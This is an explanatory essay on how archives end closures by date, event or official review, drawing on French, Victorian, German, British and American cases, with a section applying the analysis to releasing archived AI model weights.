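# Opening closed archives by date or by event, and what this implies for releasing archived AI models

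## What a closure rule has to decide

A closed record is one that an archive preserves but does not yet let the public read. Because archives keep records so that people can eventually read them, every closure needs a rule for ending it. The rule can set a date, specify an event such as a person's death or the end of a military programme, or leave the decision to an official, who judges whether opening the record would still do harm. AI developers now face a similar choice about the models they retire, which some have promised to preserve.

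### Why archives keep what they do not open

Closure is usually defended on the grounds that without it there would often be no record, even though it seems at odds with the purpose of an archive. Bridges and colleagues wrote in 1993, in a passage quoted in the Society of American Archivists' dictionary, that archivists accept restrictions "to make research possible", because many people who create records would otherwise destroy them. A minister who expects to read a private memo in next year's newspapers has good reason to shred it. Closure offers that minister a delay in return for keeping the memo, and readers benefit only if the delay ends.

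Archivists therefore insist on limits to restrictions. Their international standard is the International Council on Archives' *Principles of Access to Archives* (2012), which delegates from national archives and professional associations adopted unanimously at the council's annual general meeting. Its introduction requires restrictions to be "clear and limited in scope and duration". Principle 4 goes further and calls for restrictions "of stated duration".

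The commentary on Principle 4 makes clear that this phrase allows a closure to end with an event. The phrase alone seems to require a number of years, which would rule out closure until a person's death, since nobody can state in advance how long a person will live. Under the commentary, a restriction may run for a fixed period or "until a specified condition, such as the death of a person, has occurred". The International Council on Archives treats the principles and the commentary together as its statement of professional practice, so the commentary carries full weight. Two years later, the Council's *Technical Guidance on Managing Archives with Restrictions* (2014) applied the same reading to catalogues, saying that the public entry for a closed record should give "the date or event that will trigger the release".

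Archivists may therefore close records until an event, provided that they name the event beforehand and tell the public what it is, but they should not close records permanently. In Britain, The National Archives rejects requests for permanent closure under its *Principles for determining the access status of records on transfer* (2016), and a department has to make an unusually strong case to close records for more than 100 years.

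### Three triggers

A time trigger ends closure on a date known from the start. Many European countries have a general closure period of this kind, usually no longer than 20 or 30 years according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Memorandum to Recommendation No. R (00) 13* (2000). It applies automatically to documents whose opening would harm neither the state nor individuals. Nobody has to study the file or investigate outside events to know when it opens.

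An event trigger ends closure when a specified event occurs, on a date nobody knows in advance. *Security Classification of Information*, a manual on American secrecy practice in the online library of the Federation of American Scientists, gives the example of nuclear material in transit. Officials keep the route and timing secret before and during a shipment. Once the recipient has the material, they can generally declassify both, unless the details would reveal a pattern in later shipments.

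A review trigger ends closure when an official finds that the material is no longer sensitive enough to withhold. It is a kind of event trigger, but it behaves very differently from others because the event is a judgement made inside an office. In 2011 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) opened six documents from 1917 and 1918 about invisible ink and other secret-writing techniques. CIA's *Secret Writing* (2016) quotes Leon Panetta, the agency's director at the time of the release, on its duty to share historical information once it is "no longer sensitive".

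Trudy Huskamp Peterson, the archivist who chaired the group that drafted the Council's principles, recognises the same three endings in her commentary on them, *Principles of Access to Archives* (Peterson, 2024). "No restriction endures forever", she writes: a restriction lasts for a set period, until an event, or until enough time has passed that disclosure will do no harm. Someone has to judge when that much time has passed, so in practice the third ending is a review trigger.

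### Harm, trigger, certifier, default

Whoever writes a closure rule has to decide four things: what triggers the opening, what harm the closure guards against, who declares the closure over, and what happens if nobody does anything.

A closure rule should first identify the harm it is meant to prevent, because the trigger for opening the archive ought to follow from that harm. The International Council on Archives wants restrictions that the law does not impose to rest on "a specific harm" that for a time outweighs the benefit of disclosure. The *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), a non-binding code for secrecy laws better known as the Tshwane Principles, recommend that officials write down how serious and how likely the harm would be. An archivist who knows that a medical file is closed to protect the patient can work out that the patient's death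 matters and the doctor's does not, which would be impossible from a stamp reading only "closed".

The certifier is the person or body that declares that the trigger has occurred. If the trigger is a date, the job is nearly clerical, and the International Council on Archives recommends checking once a year and releasing whatever has reached the required age. If the trigger is a death, the certifier has to do some research, and the same guidance mentions a published obituary or a personnel file as evidence. If the trigger is a review, the certifier makes the entire decision, so the certifier's interests matter a great deal.

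*CIA Declassifies Documents from World War I* (Aftergood, 2011) recounts how hard the CIA fought to keep the invisible-ink documents secret. The James Madison Project sued for them in 1998. The agency replied that its officers still used some of the methods, and in 2002 a federal court accepted that argument. Requesters then tried another route, and in December 2010 their appeal reached the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which often overturns agencies' claims of secrecy. The CIA released the documents a few months later, before the panel had acted. Panetta credited "recent advancements in technology". Aftergood could not tell what those advancements were, and the prospect of a ruling by the panel explains the timing at least as well as new technology does.

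Finally, a closure rule has to decide what happens to a document if everyone forgets about it. Under an American executive order of 1982, as the FAS manual explains, an official who could set neither a date nor an event for declassification marked the document "Originating Agency's Determination Required". Only the agency that had classified the document could then release it, so it stayed secret if the agency did nothing. The Tshwane Principles reverse this default. The law sets a maximum period, and a document stays secret beyond it only in exceptional circumstances, after a different decision-maker makes a new decision and sets a new deadline. Without such a decision, closure ends at the deadline even if the awaited event has not occurred or nobody has certified it. British practice is between the two. When a department cannot name an opening date, The National Archives has it name a date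 for another review, usually ten years later.

Some closures have no default. The truth commission that investigated El Salvador's civil war published its findings in 1993 and sent its records to the United Nations in New York. Peterson describes them as closed with no time limit and no procedure for gaining access, although the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has since required El Salvador to account for a massacre that the records bear on. United Nations staff have also read the closure as a ban on preservation work, so the fragile electronic and audiovisual records are decaying and could be lost before anyone is allowed to see them.

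### Sensitive lifetime and the two errors

A record's sensitive lifetime is the period during which disclosing it would still do the harm that justified closing it. An ideal closure rule would open every record when that period ends. The National Archives limits closure on the ground that "sensitivity reduces over time", and for personal data it equates the sensitive lifetime with the life of the person concerned. Under an American directive in the Federal Register (1995), officials were to look for a date or event, less than ten years away, that "coincides with the lapse of the information's national security sensitivity".

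Nobody knows the sensitive lifetime when the closure begins, and experts have disagreed widely even about how long a secret can be kept. The FAS manual collects some of their opinions. In 1970, a Defense Science Board task force thought that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years, and that others might well learn it within one. Vannevar Bush had pointed out in 1948 that American work on detecting submarines had stayed secret for years, which greatly benefited the country in the Second World War. John Foster, a former director of Pentagon research, told Congress in 1974 that no formula could set the right number of years for a piece of equipment, because it depended on technology, espionage and politics. The manual's own figures range from about five years before some conventional weapons technology becomes obsolete to more than 40 years of continuous secrecy for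 some nuclear information.

The triggers are different ways of handling uncertainty about when material will stop being sensitive. Setting a date means guessing how long the sensitivity will last, while choosing an event means guessing what will end it, which is often easier. Review postpones the guess until somebody knows more, but it relies on that person to look and to be candid about the result.

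Any closure rule can open a record too early or too late. If a record opens too early, the harm that closure was meant to prevent can still happen. Peterson describes experiments in Guatemala between 1946 and 1948 in which the United States Public Health Service and its partners tried to infect soldiers and prisoners with syphilis and gonorrhoea. The lead researcher took the records home and gave them to a university in 1990, but kept control of access until death. Control then passed to a dean, who apparently had not looked at the files before letting a historian see everything. They contained the names and photographs of the subjects, some of whom were still alive. The researcher's death changed who controlled access, but it did not affect how long the records would stay sensitive, which depended on how long the subjects lived.

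Opening too late does damage that is harder to see. The United States set off 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and a tribunal later needed American records of what had happened to divide compensation among the islanders. Officials released thousands of pages but declassified some documents only in part and withheld others. Under pressure to start paying, the tribunal went ahead on incomplete information. The manual in the FAS library, written from the classifier's point of view, describes the harm of excessive secrecy mainly as money spent on guarding things unnecessarily. That measure leaves out the harm to people like the islanders, who needed the records.

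The errors also differ in how far an archive can correct them. If it has kept a record closed for too long, it can still open it, though it cannot give back the lost years. It can do very little about a record it opened too soon, because readers cannot unlearn a name and the International Council on Archives asks archivists not to support attempts to close information that is already public.

### Why model weights are a harder case

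Weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the parameters a model uses to process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If the developer lets anyone download them, they are open weights. An archived model is one that the developer has withdrawn from service, keeping the weights unpublished. Like a closed file, it is in storage and outsiders cannot access it.

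Archived models resemble archived documents less once they are released. Someone who reads an old formula for invisible ink still has to buy and mix the chemicals, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights has a working model and can modify it. The same report finds that users can remove built-in safeguards more easily when the weights are open, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) records that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Developers also cannot reliably remove a dangerous capability from a model the way an archivist blacks out a few sentences of a partly sensitive file and releases the rest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists reliable methods for making a model "unlearn" such a capability as something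 researchers need to develop.

Releasing a model's weights is also hard to reverse. A developer that discovers a hazard in a model it serves from its own computers can patch the model or switch it off. Once the weights are public, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* explains, nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing their copies, and nobody can centrally monitor what they do with them. A document on the internet is just as hard to recall, but people can keep running copies of a model and adapting them to uses nobody foresaw at release.

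Opening too early is therefore the worse error for weights, but that doesn't justify keeping them closed permanently. Open weights help researchers, and a model may be sensitive for only a short time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. A model that was dangerous to release in one year may, a few years later, add little to what everyone can already download. But it may still be dangerous, and a developer that guesses wrong cannot take the weights back. A closure rule has to decide whether to open weights on a set date, after a specified event, or when somebody finds that the danger has passed.

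## Fixed periods: how a date stands in for lost sensitivity

A fixed period is a time trigger that uses a record's age as a stand-in for lost sensitivity. Legislators or archivists estimate how long a kind of record remains harmful to disclose and write that number of years into a rule.

### When the clock starts

French law counts a closure period from the date of the document or, if the document belongs to a file, from the date of the latest document in that file. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, quotes the statute in its judgment *Association des archivistes français et autres* (2021). Archives d'Alsace's guide for readers, *Principaux régime de communicabilité des Archives publiques*, gives the same starting point for every French period unless the law provides otherwise.

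A defence file with papers from 1950 to 1970 therefore opens as a whole 50 years after its last page, when its first page is 70 years old. A reader cannot tell from the date on a single page whether that page is open. The French government made this point in February 2021, when it answered a written question from the deputy Loïc Kervran (*IGI n°1300 et communication des archives publiques*) by saying that nobody could assume that every classified document from before 1970 was already open.

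The Australian state of Victoria counts from the year an agency created the records, but applies this to whole consignments, the batches in which agencies hand records over. Public Record Office Victoria's *Closure of Public Records under Section 9 of the Public Records Act* explains that files arranged alphabetically by surname mix old and new papers, so the archive has to count from the most recent record in the consignment. Where an agency filed its papers by date, the archive releases them progressively. Two equally sensitive letters from 1950 can therefore open decades apart because one office filed by name and the other by year.

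### Why some periods are longer

The Sénat's *L'essentiel sur… l'article 19 du projet de loi* (2021), a briefing by the culture committee of the French upper house, gives the schedule as it stood in June of that year. Its main entries are these:

| Closure | Records |
|---|---|
| None | Public records in general, including registers of deaths |
| 25 years | Government deliberations, foreign relations, currency and public credit, trade secrets |
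| 50 years | Defence secrets, state security, private life, judgements on named people |
| 75 years | Police investigations, court cases, notaries' records, registers of births and marriages |
| 100 years | Police and court records about minors; defence secrets that could endanger identifiable people |
| Permanent | Information that would help someone make, use or locate weapons of mass destruction |

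Medical records also stay closed for 25 years, counted from the patient's death. The 100-year period for defence secrets covers records about intelligence agents, according to the Service interministériel des Archives de France's *Délais de communicabilité des archives publiques* (2017).

The schedule reflects a political choice as well as an estimate. FranceArchives' *Les nouveaux délais de communications des archives publiques* lists the periods before and after the 2008 reform. Thirty years became 25 for government deliberations, 60 became 50 for private life, and 100 became 75 for notaries' records. During the debate, the Sénat had voted for 75 years on private life, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. The periods became shorter because Parliament accepted more risk in exchange for earlier access, not because the records had become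 less sensitive.

Victoria's periods have a more definite aim, which is to keep personal records closed for the likely lifetime of the people in them. Public Record Office Victoria's *Public Records Act 1973 Sub-Section 9 (2) Closure of Personal Records* gives 75 years for records about adults and 99 for records about children. Someone who was 20 when a welfare officer opened a file would be 95 after 75 years. A five-year-old in the same file would be 80, and quite possibly alive, but would be 104 after 99 years. Childhood records may also be more painful to disclose. Queensland State Archives' *Determining records access* advises that privacy concerns fade with time but that records about children "may remain highly sensitive". Victoria suggests 30, 40 or 50 years for staff files, where the worry is that people may still be in the workforce.

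The archive admits that the 75- and 99-year periods are "to some extent, arbitrary". Lifetimes vary, and the rule is the same however old an adult was when the record was made.

### What happens on the day

When a fixed period ends, little has to be done that day to open the records. Victoria opens hundreds of files every 1 January. Times News Group's *New files opened* (2023) reported that the 2023 files included records of the 1940s underworld and social workers' patient histories. In the United States, under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010), classified records of permanent historical value are declassified on 31 December of the year in which they turn 25, "whether or not the records have been reviewed", unless an exemption applies.

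Readers who cannot wait for the date can request early access. French law lets anyone ask to see a closed record early, but access requires the consent of the service that produced it. Victoria grants special access only in exceptional circumstances and normally refuses biographers and genealogists, because their work would identify the people the closure protects. These exceptions make a long closure period easier to tolerate, but each request takes staff time that the fixed date was supposed to save.

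### The best single date

Suppose an archive must choose one opening date, T years away, for a class of records that stay sensitive for different lengths of time. Let F(T) be the share of those records that are no longer sensitive after T years. Let h be the harm from each year a record is open while still sensitive, and w the loss from each year it stays closed after it stops being sensitive.

Now consider putting the opening off by one more year. For the share F(T) of records that are already harmless, the extra year costs w each. For the remaining share, 1 − F(T), it avoids a cost of h each. Waiting is worthwhile as long as h × (1 − F(T)) is greater than w × F(T), and it stops being worthwhile when the two are equal. Rearranging gives the best date:

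**F(T) = h / (h + w)**

If a year of exposure is as bad as a year of needless closure, the archive should open the class when half its records have become harmless. If exposure is nine times as bad, it should wait until nine-tenths have. Shopkeepers use the same reasoning to decide how much perishable stock to order, weighing the cost of running out against the cost of throwing stock away.

To turn that share into a number of years, the archive needs a rough distribution of how long records stay sensitive. If that distribution is exponential with a mean of 20 years, a record still sensitive today has the same chance of becoming harmless in the next year however old it is, and F(T) = 1 − e^(−T/20). With h = 9 and w = 1, F(T) has to reach 0.9, so T = 20 × ln 10, or about 46 years.

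The expected loss per record is also about 46, in units of one year's needless closure. At 46 years, a tenth of the records are still sensitive and will stay so for another 20 years on average, which adds 0.1 × 20 × 9 = 18. Needless closure of the others adds about 28. The loss and the date are the same number because, with exponential lifetimes, the smallest achievable loss is always w × T. Opening at the mean lifetime of 20 years would raise the loss to about 74, and waiting 100 years would raise it to about 81.

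These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real class of records. The formula also holds only if harm builds up year by year. Opening a file that names an informant may do all its damage in the first week, in which case the harm from opening it early doesn't depend on how many sensitive years were left.

Even so, the example helps interpret a schedule like the French one. The best date moves from 46 years to 92 if the average sensitive lifetime doubles to 40 years, or if the lifetime stays at 20 years but a year of exposure becomes 99 times as harmful as a year of needless closure. France closes ordinary defence secrets for 50 years and those that could endanger identifiable people for 100. A longer sensitive lifetime or greater harm from exposure could justify the doubling. For intelligence agents both probably apply, since agents can live for many decades and exposure could get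 them killed.

### One date for unlike records

The whole loss in the example comes from giving one date to records that stay sensitive for different lengths of time. If every record in the class stayed sensitive for exactly 20 years, the archive could open them all at 20 years and lose nothing. Instead, half of them become harmless within 14 years but stay closed for at least another 32 because others take longer, and a tenth are still sensitive when they open.

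Victoria's archive also reports that when it opens a group of personal records, some of the people in them are likely to be alive and many will be long dead. It could separate these cases better by sorting records more finely, but it lacks the resources to decide on individual documents. It makes one decision for each consignment, and generally closes the whole consignment if some of the material needs withholding.

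In return, the archive gets a rule that takes little work to apply and lets readers predict when records will open. When the French government proposed closing some military records for an indefinite period in 2021, the Sénat's culture committee objected that historians need to know opening dates to plan their research. Students have deadlines they cannot move, and the committee feared that they would gradually abandon subjects whose records might not become available.

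A date is also hard to manipulate. An official who wants to keep a file closed cannot do so by losing a letter or putting off a meeting, and has to get the rule changed or find an exemption. The French method of counting has one weakness. The period runs from the latest document in a file, so adding a recent paper to an old file postpones the opening of everything in it.

An archive could reduce the loss caused by fixed periods if it opened records after an event that tracks their declining sensitivity more closely than age does. It would have to give up some of the certainty that a fixed date provides.

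### The French declassification stamp

A date has these advantages only if it takes effect by itself. In France, for about ten years, it officially did not.

The archives law of 2008 made defence secrets available "as of right" after 50 years, or 100 where disclosure could endanger identifiable people. In 2011, article 63 of a government instruction on defence secrecy, IGI 1300, allowed archives to release a classified document only after declassification, however long the closure period. The deputy Cécile Untermaier quoted the article in *Limitation de l'accès aux archives publiques*. Declassification required a formal decision by the authority that had issued the document, or its successor, and then a stamp on the paper. The 2011 version covered documents from after 1950. A new version in November 2020 extended coverage back to 1934.

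For years many archives ignored the requirement and followed the 2008 law. In July 2019, according to Kervran, the government's defence and security secretariat demanded strict compliance. Kervran put the number of documents affected at several tens of millions. Staff had to find them one at a time in boxes that also held papers that had never been classified, and the armed forces ministry had already hired 30 people on contract to do it. Archives now withheld documents they had previously handed over freely.

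When the deputy Sylvie Tolmont asked about the restrictions in July 2020, in *La restriction d'accès aux archives du service historique de la défense*, the ministry justified them by citing the penal code. Since 1994 the code had counted any classified document as a defence secret, with no expiry date. On this reading, an archivist who handed over a stamped document from the 1940s might be committing a crime, with a maximum penalty of seven years in prison and a fine of €100,000.

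But the remedy replaced a time trigger with a review trigger, so closure ended when an official acted rather than after 50 years. The claimants who later went to court complained that the instruction set no deadline for officials and did not limit their grounds for refusing. The ministry's attempts to speed up declassification made the stamp harder to defend. It let the head of the military archives declassify documents from before late October 1946 by the box, and planned to extend this to everything from before August 1954. An official who clears a whole box at once is hardly judging each paper's sensitivity, so for those boxes the stamp seems to have protected little except the archivist's legal position.

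Associations of archivists and historians challenged the instruction, together with a group that campaigns for the truth about people who disappeared in the Algerian war. At the hearing on 16 June 2021 the public rapporteur, a member of the court who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, sided with them. The Collectif « Accès aux archives publiques »'s *Le rapporteur public du Conseil d'État désavoue le gouvernement* (2021) reports that the rapporteur thought the government had invented the requirement just as the archives of that war were opening, and deplored the cost. This is the claimants' press release, and they had reason to pick the harshest phrases.

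On 2 July 2021, the Conseil d'État reached the same result from the wording of the 2008 law. It held that classified archives open as of right after 50 or 100 years, even if nobody has declassified them, and that the only exception is information about weapons of mass destruction. The prime minister therefore could not add a condition by instruction. The court annulled the requirement in the 2020 version and did not rule on the 2011 version, which had lapsed the day before.

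Parliament then wrote the principle into the law of 30 July 2021, which ends a document's classification automatically when its closure period expires, although the same law extends closure for some military and intelligence records. According to the minutes in the Conseil supérieur des archives' *Séance du 21 septembre 2021* (2021), Jean-Charles Bédague of the national archives administration said that the law had opened hundreds of thousands of classified documents. Céline Guyon, president of the archivists' association, answered that the court had already opened them before the law existed. The armed forces ministry's account supports Guyon. In December 2021 the ministry told the deputy Michel Larive, in *Archives*, that archives had stopped applying the stamp requirement from the date of the ruling. The law added protection against the penal code, which the government had cited to justify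 the stamp.

Bédague (2021), in *Un an d'actualités juridiques*, reports that the government also now requires officials to mark a document with the date its classification expires when they first classify it. In most cases, that date falls long before the 50 years are up.

### American ten-year dates

Writing a date on a document does not help if nobody has to act on it. American officials had been setting such dates for years, and often chose short periods. The *2010 Report to the President* by ISOO, the office that oversees classification, found that agencies set a limit of ten years or less in 74 percent of their original classification decisions, the highest share up to then.

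Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a private research group that collects declassified records, complained in 2011 that the documents would not be declassified when the ten years were up. Researchers would still have to file a request, either under the Freedom of Information Act or for a mandatory declassification review, and then wait for an agency to process it. For a reader, such a ten-year date only marks when a request ought to succeed.

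The National Security Archive's researchers recommended making these dates automatic. *Transforming the Security Classification System* (2012), a report to the president by the Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, proposed something similar for information that is sensitive only for a short time. Officials would mark the information as short-term when they created it, and it would be declassified at the set date or event without further review or exemption.

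Automatic declassification does not by itself make a document available to readers. *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (David, 2007) studies the American programme that began in 1995 and first applied automatic declassification to huge numbers of old records. Agencies declassified a fairly large share of what they reviewed but exempted many high-level documents, and major problems kept the public from using records that were no longer secret.

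## Openings tied to a person's death

A closure of 75 years is a guess about when the people in a file will be dead. An archive that can find out when they died doesn't need to guess, and many closure rules open a record when the person it concerns dies. Death suits this purpose better than most events because it happens on one day, a public office usually registers it, and people rarely dispute whether it has occurred. It also ends or weakens the interest that closure protects, such as a patient's interest in not losing a job over a diagnosis.

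Lawmakers disagree about how much of that interest survives death. British data protection law covers only the living, so a personal record can open as soon as somebody proves the death. Switzerland closes sensitive files indexed by name for 50 years but ends the closure three years after the person dies, under the statute reproduced in droit-bilingue.ch's *Bundesgesetz vom 26. Juni 1998 über die Archivierung* (1998). Germany keeps records closed for ten years after a death, and France keeps medical secrets closed for 25. These periods are anchored, meaning that their length is fixed but their start date depends on when the person dies.

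The extra years after a person's death make most sense as protection for the family. Germany's Federal Archives Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, *Gesetz über die Nutzung und Sicherung von Archivgut des Bundes*, 2017) explicitly protects relatives, from grandparents to grandchildren, even after the period ends. The archive must restrict or refuse access if it has reason to believe that opening a file would harm their legitimate interests.

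### Proving that somebody has died

Somebody has to tell the archive that a person has died, which can take a lot of work, as with the 1939 Register. The British government compiled this list of about 40 million civilians in England and Wales on 29 September 1939 and used it to issue identity cards and ration books. According to The National Archives' *How to look for records of... 1939 Register*, each person's entry stays closed for 100 years from birth or until proof of death.

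Much of the proof of death came from existing records. The National Health Service used the register from 1948 and noted deaths in it until 1991, so those entries are open. Findmypast, a genealogy company that publishes the register online, compared names and birth dates with the official death indexes for England and Wales, and opened many entries where they matched exactly. If these checks missed a death, a member of the public has to send proof, usually a death certificate. Findmypast checks an entry free for subscribers who have found it themselves, while The National Archives charges people who ask it to search. Family Tree's *Almost 400,000 individuals available to search on the 1939 Register* reports that a single release opened the entries of 389,600 people, some because of their age and others after a death notice or a request.

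Deaths outside the United Kingdom, including most deaths in the Second World War, rarely reached the register, so the gaps in this system are not random. A clerk born in 1920 who registered as a civilian, joined the army and died in Italy in 1943 could still have had a closed entry when the register went online in 2015. It would have stayed closed until 2020 unless a relative sent a certificate. A neighbour of the same age who died at home in 1985 would probably have had an open entry from the start.

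Entries are also sometimes opened by mistake while the person is still alive. Findmypast has a button for reporting this, and the archive can then close the entry again. Closing it keeps out new readers, but anyone who has already copied the person's address and date of birth still has them.

### When nobody can find the date

If a rule requires proof of death before a record can open, it also needs a substitute date, or a missing certificate could keep the record closed forever. French law closes medical secrets for 25 years from the patient's death, or for 120 years from birth if the date of death is unknown (MSH Mondes, *Article L213-2 du code du patrimoine*, 2020).

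If a patient was born in 1920 and died in 1980, the medical file opens in 2005 if the archivist knows the date of death, and in 2040 if not. Without that date, readers wait 35 years longer, although the patient has the same interest in privacy in both cases.

The delay depends on how long the patient lived. If the patient is known to have died at age *a*, the file opens *a* + 25 years after birth. If the date of death is unknown, it opens 120 years after birth, a delay of 95 − *a* years. The delay is 35 years for someone who died at 60 and 90 years for a child who died at five. For someone who lived past 95, the file opens sooner under the 120-year rule, less than 25 years after the death.

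Before the 2008 reform, France kept medical records closed for 150 years from the patient's birth, according to AP-HP's *Loi n° 2008-696 du 15 juillet 2008 relative aux archives*. Under that rule, nobody would have had to look for the same patient's death certificate, but the file would have stayed closed for another 65 years, until 2070.

Other countries use different substitutes. Austria's rule, in JUSLINE's *§ 11 BarchG Veröffentlichung von Werken* (2018), works the same way but governs the publication of personal data rather than access to the file.

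| Rule | Death date known | Death date not found | Born 1920, died 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, medical secrets | 25 years after death | 120 years after birth | 2005 or 2040 |
| Germany, files about a person | 10 years after death | 100 years after birth | 1990 or 2020 |
| Austria, publishing personal data | 10 years after death | 110 years after birth | 1990 or 2030 |
| Britain, 1939 Register | On proof of death | 100 years after birth | 1980 or 2020 |

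(German files also stay closed for at least 30 years after their creation, so a file from 1970 could not open before 2000. The British dates show when the rule would allow opening, which for 1980 is long before the register was online.)

An archive that presumes people dead at 100 may open the records of some who are still alive, which would almost never happen if it waited until 120. The right age depends on how much opening the records could harm a living person. In Britain, The National Archives assumes a lifetime of 100 years for the 1939 Register, which gives little more than an address, a birth date and an occupation. It keeps military service records, which include medical information, closed until 115 years after birth.

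The German Act also limits how hard an archivist has to look for the year of death. The substitute date applies if finding that year would take disproportionate effort, not only if the search fails. If the date of birth can't be found without such effort either, closure ends 60 years after the file was created. As a result, a file can open earlier when the archivist knows less about the person. For example, if a 1950 file concerns someone born in 1920 whose date of death is unknown, it can open in 2010 if the archivist doesn't know the birth date either, but otherwise only in 2020. The same happens whenever the person was under 40 when the file was created.

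A missing death date matters less where death can only shorten a closure. French police and court records open after 75 years, or 25 years after the person's death if that is sooner. A court file that ends in 1960, about someone who died in 1980, opens in 2005 if a reader can prove the date of death, and in 2035 otherwise. French death registers are open to the public immediately, so a reader can look for that proof without permission.

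### Thurgood Marshall's papers

All these rules assume that the closure protects the person whose death ends it. But donors of private papers often write the rule themselves and tie it to their own deaths, regardless of who else appears in the papers.

Thurgood Marshall, who had recently retired from the United States Supreme Court, signed an agreement with the Library of Congress on 24 October 1991. Under its terms, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Marshall's Paper Trail*, the library would make the collection available after his death, "at the discretion of the Library", to people engaged in serious research. Marshall died in January 1993, and the library opened the papers at once. It made no announcement, and most of the court seems to have learned of the opening in May, when *The Washington Post* published three days of stories about the justices' private deliberations. Some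 of the documents were only two years old, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How the Supreme Court locks away its own history* (2026), and most of the justices they described were still hearing cases.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist accused the Library of Congress of "bad judgment" and claimed to speak for a majority of the active justices, according to the library's own account. Marshall's widow, Cecilia Marshall, said her husband had not expected the papers to open while any justice he had served with was alive. The Los Angeles Times' *GOVERNMENT WATCH : Marshall Plan* reports her claim but sides with the library. The librarian, James Billington, kept the papers open, citing the written agreement and a personal meeting with Marshall.

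The library had the better reading of the agreement. The historian Harold Hyman, writing for the American Historical Association (1994), pointed out that other donors, including justices, had closed their papers for some years or until all their sitting colleagues had died. Marshall, a lifelong lawyer, set neither condition. Hyman also saw nothing in the published excerpts that could damage the court.

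But Rehnquist's complaint concerned the justices' interest in arguing and changing their minds in private. Marshall's colleagues still on the court shared that interest equally, so his death did not end it. If the interest deserved protection at all, that protection should have lasted for as long as they were serving.

Some later closures depend on the deaths or retirements of colleagues instead. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who died in 2020, closed each case file until every judge or justice who took part in the case has died. Sandra Day O'Connor closed the later part of her papers until everyone who served with her has retired. Vladeck, a law professor who surveyed these restrictions in September 2026, explains that Antonin Scalia's Supreme Court case files open term by term, as the last of the other justices from each term dies. The files from the later terms will probably stay closed for at least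 another 30 years, until the last of eight justices dies. Warren Burger left the court in 1986, and his papers are due to open in December 2033, ten years after the death of the last justice who served with him.

Other justices had their papers open a set number of years after their deaths. Harry Blackmun chose five years, according to the Library of Congress (2004), and Byron White chose ten. David Souter chose 50 and died in May 2025, so his papers will open in 2075, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Souter's Papers Will Be Available In The Year 2075* (2025) notes. Each justice owns his or her papers and can set any terms, so the range from no delay to 50 years has little to do with differences in the papers. After the Marshall dispute, an attempt to agree on common timelines failed.

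The law librarian Susan David deMaine has proposed counting from retirement instead. Congress would open a justice's case files between ten and twenty years after the justice leaves the court, regardless of which other justices are still serving. Retirement is as easy to prove as death, and by then the court should have finished with the matters in the papers. By Vladeck's count, the papers of Rehnquist, O'Connor, Souter and John Paul Stevens would already be fully open.

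### A diary and the family in it

*Limitations to Use* (Hyam, 1986) describes a Canadian case in which a man in the prime of life gave an archive his papers, including a diary that was to stay closed until ten years after his death. Everyone expected him to live another thirty or forty years, which would have kept the diary closed for forty or fifty, but he died very soon after making the gift.

Researchers waited for the ten years to pass. With about a month left, the archivist preparing the diary for release read it and found that it was intensely personal and that releasing it would invade the privacy of the man's family. The archivist therefore extended the closure.

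The rule failed in two ways. The donor's early death cut the closure to about a quarter of its expected length, and it did not reduce the harm, because the people exposed were relatives who were still alive. If the donor had lived a long life, the second mistake would have gone unnoticed, since many of those relatives might have died by then too. The archivist's intervention protected the family, but it also showed researchers who had relied on the promised opening that an archivist could withdraw it at the last minute.

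### The Belfast interviews

The death of one participant in Boston College's Belfast Project had consequences for others who had agreed to the same terms. The project recorded former members of republican and loyalist paramilitary groups talking about the conflict in Northern Ireland. Library Journal's *Boston College Oral History Project Faces Ongoing Legal Issues* reports that about 50 interviews were recorded from the project's launch in 2001 until 2006. According to a court statement by the college's librarian, Robert O'Neill, published by the Network of Concerned Historians, the form participants signed promised that no part of an interview would be released until the interviewee approved it or died, whichever came first.

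Brendan Hughes, a former member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), died in 2008. His death freed the project's director, the journalist Ed Moloney, to use his interviews, and Moloney published a book based on them in 2010. In spring 2011, the American authorities subpoenaed the college on behalf of British investigators for the interviews with Hughes and with Dolours Price, another former IRA member, who was still alive. The investigators hoped to learn about the disappearance of Jean McConville, a mother of ten whom the IRA was suspected of abducting and killing in 1972. They also sought "any and all interviews" with information about her abduction and death, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

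The college handed over the Hughes interviews because Hughes was dead, but went to court to protect the Price interviews, according to Courthouse News Service. A federal judge ordered it to surrender the material. In May 2013 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld part of that order and overturned the rest, so the college had to hand over less but still could not keep the promise it had made.

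Someone describing an underground organisation also describes its other members, but the promise treated each interview as if it concerned only the speaker. Hughes's death therefore opened an account of events in which living people might have taken part. The book probably also helped bring about the subpoena by showing outsiders what kind of material the archive held.

Waiting until the last participant had died would have kept the Hughes interviews out of the book. It would not have stopped a subpoena, because a closure rule binds the archive and its readers, not a court investigating a killing. The college knew this and guaranteed confidentiality only as far as American law allowed. Affidavits cited in Times Higher Education's *Law and academy clash in the long shadow of the gun* show that it had also warned Moloney about court orders. It is less clear whether the interviewees understood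 the limit, because according to the same article they were told that the tapes would stay closed until they died. If a court obtained the tapes sooner, someone who had described an unsolved killing could go to prison.

The case left archivists unsure what they could promise. In *Archives Beyond the Pale*, George (2013) asks whether the law should protect archival collections from such demands, or whether archivists should avoid seeking an "archival privilege". Without one, an archivist who accepts dangerous testimony can honestly promise to withhold it from readers, but not from prosecutors.

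### What archivists advise donors

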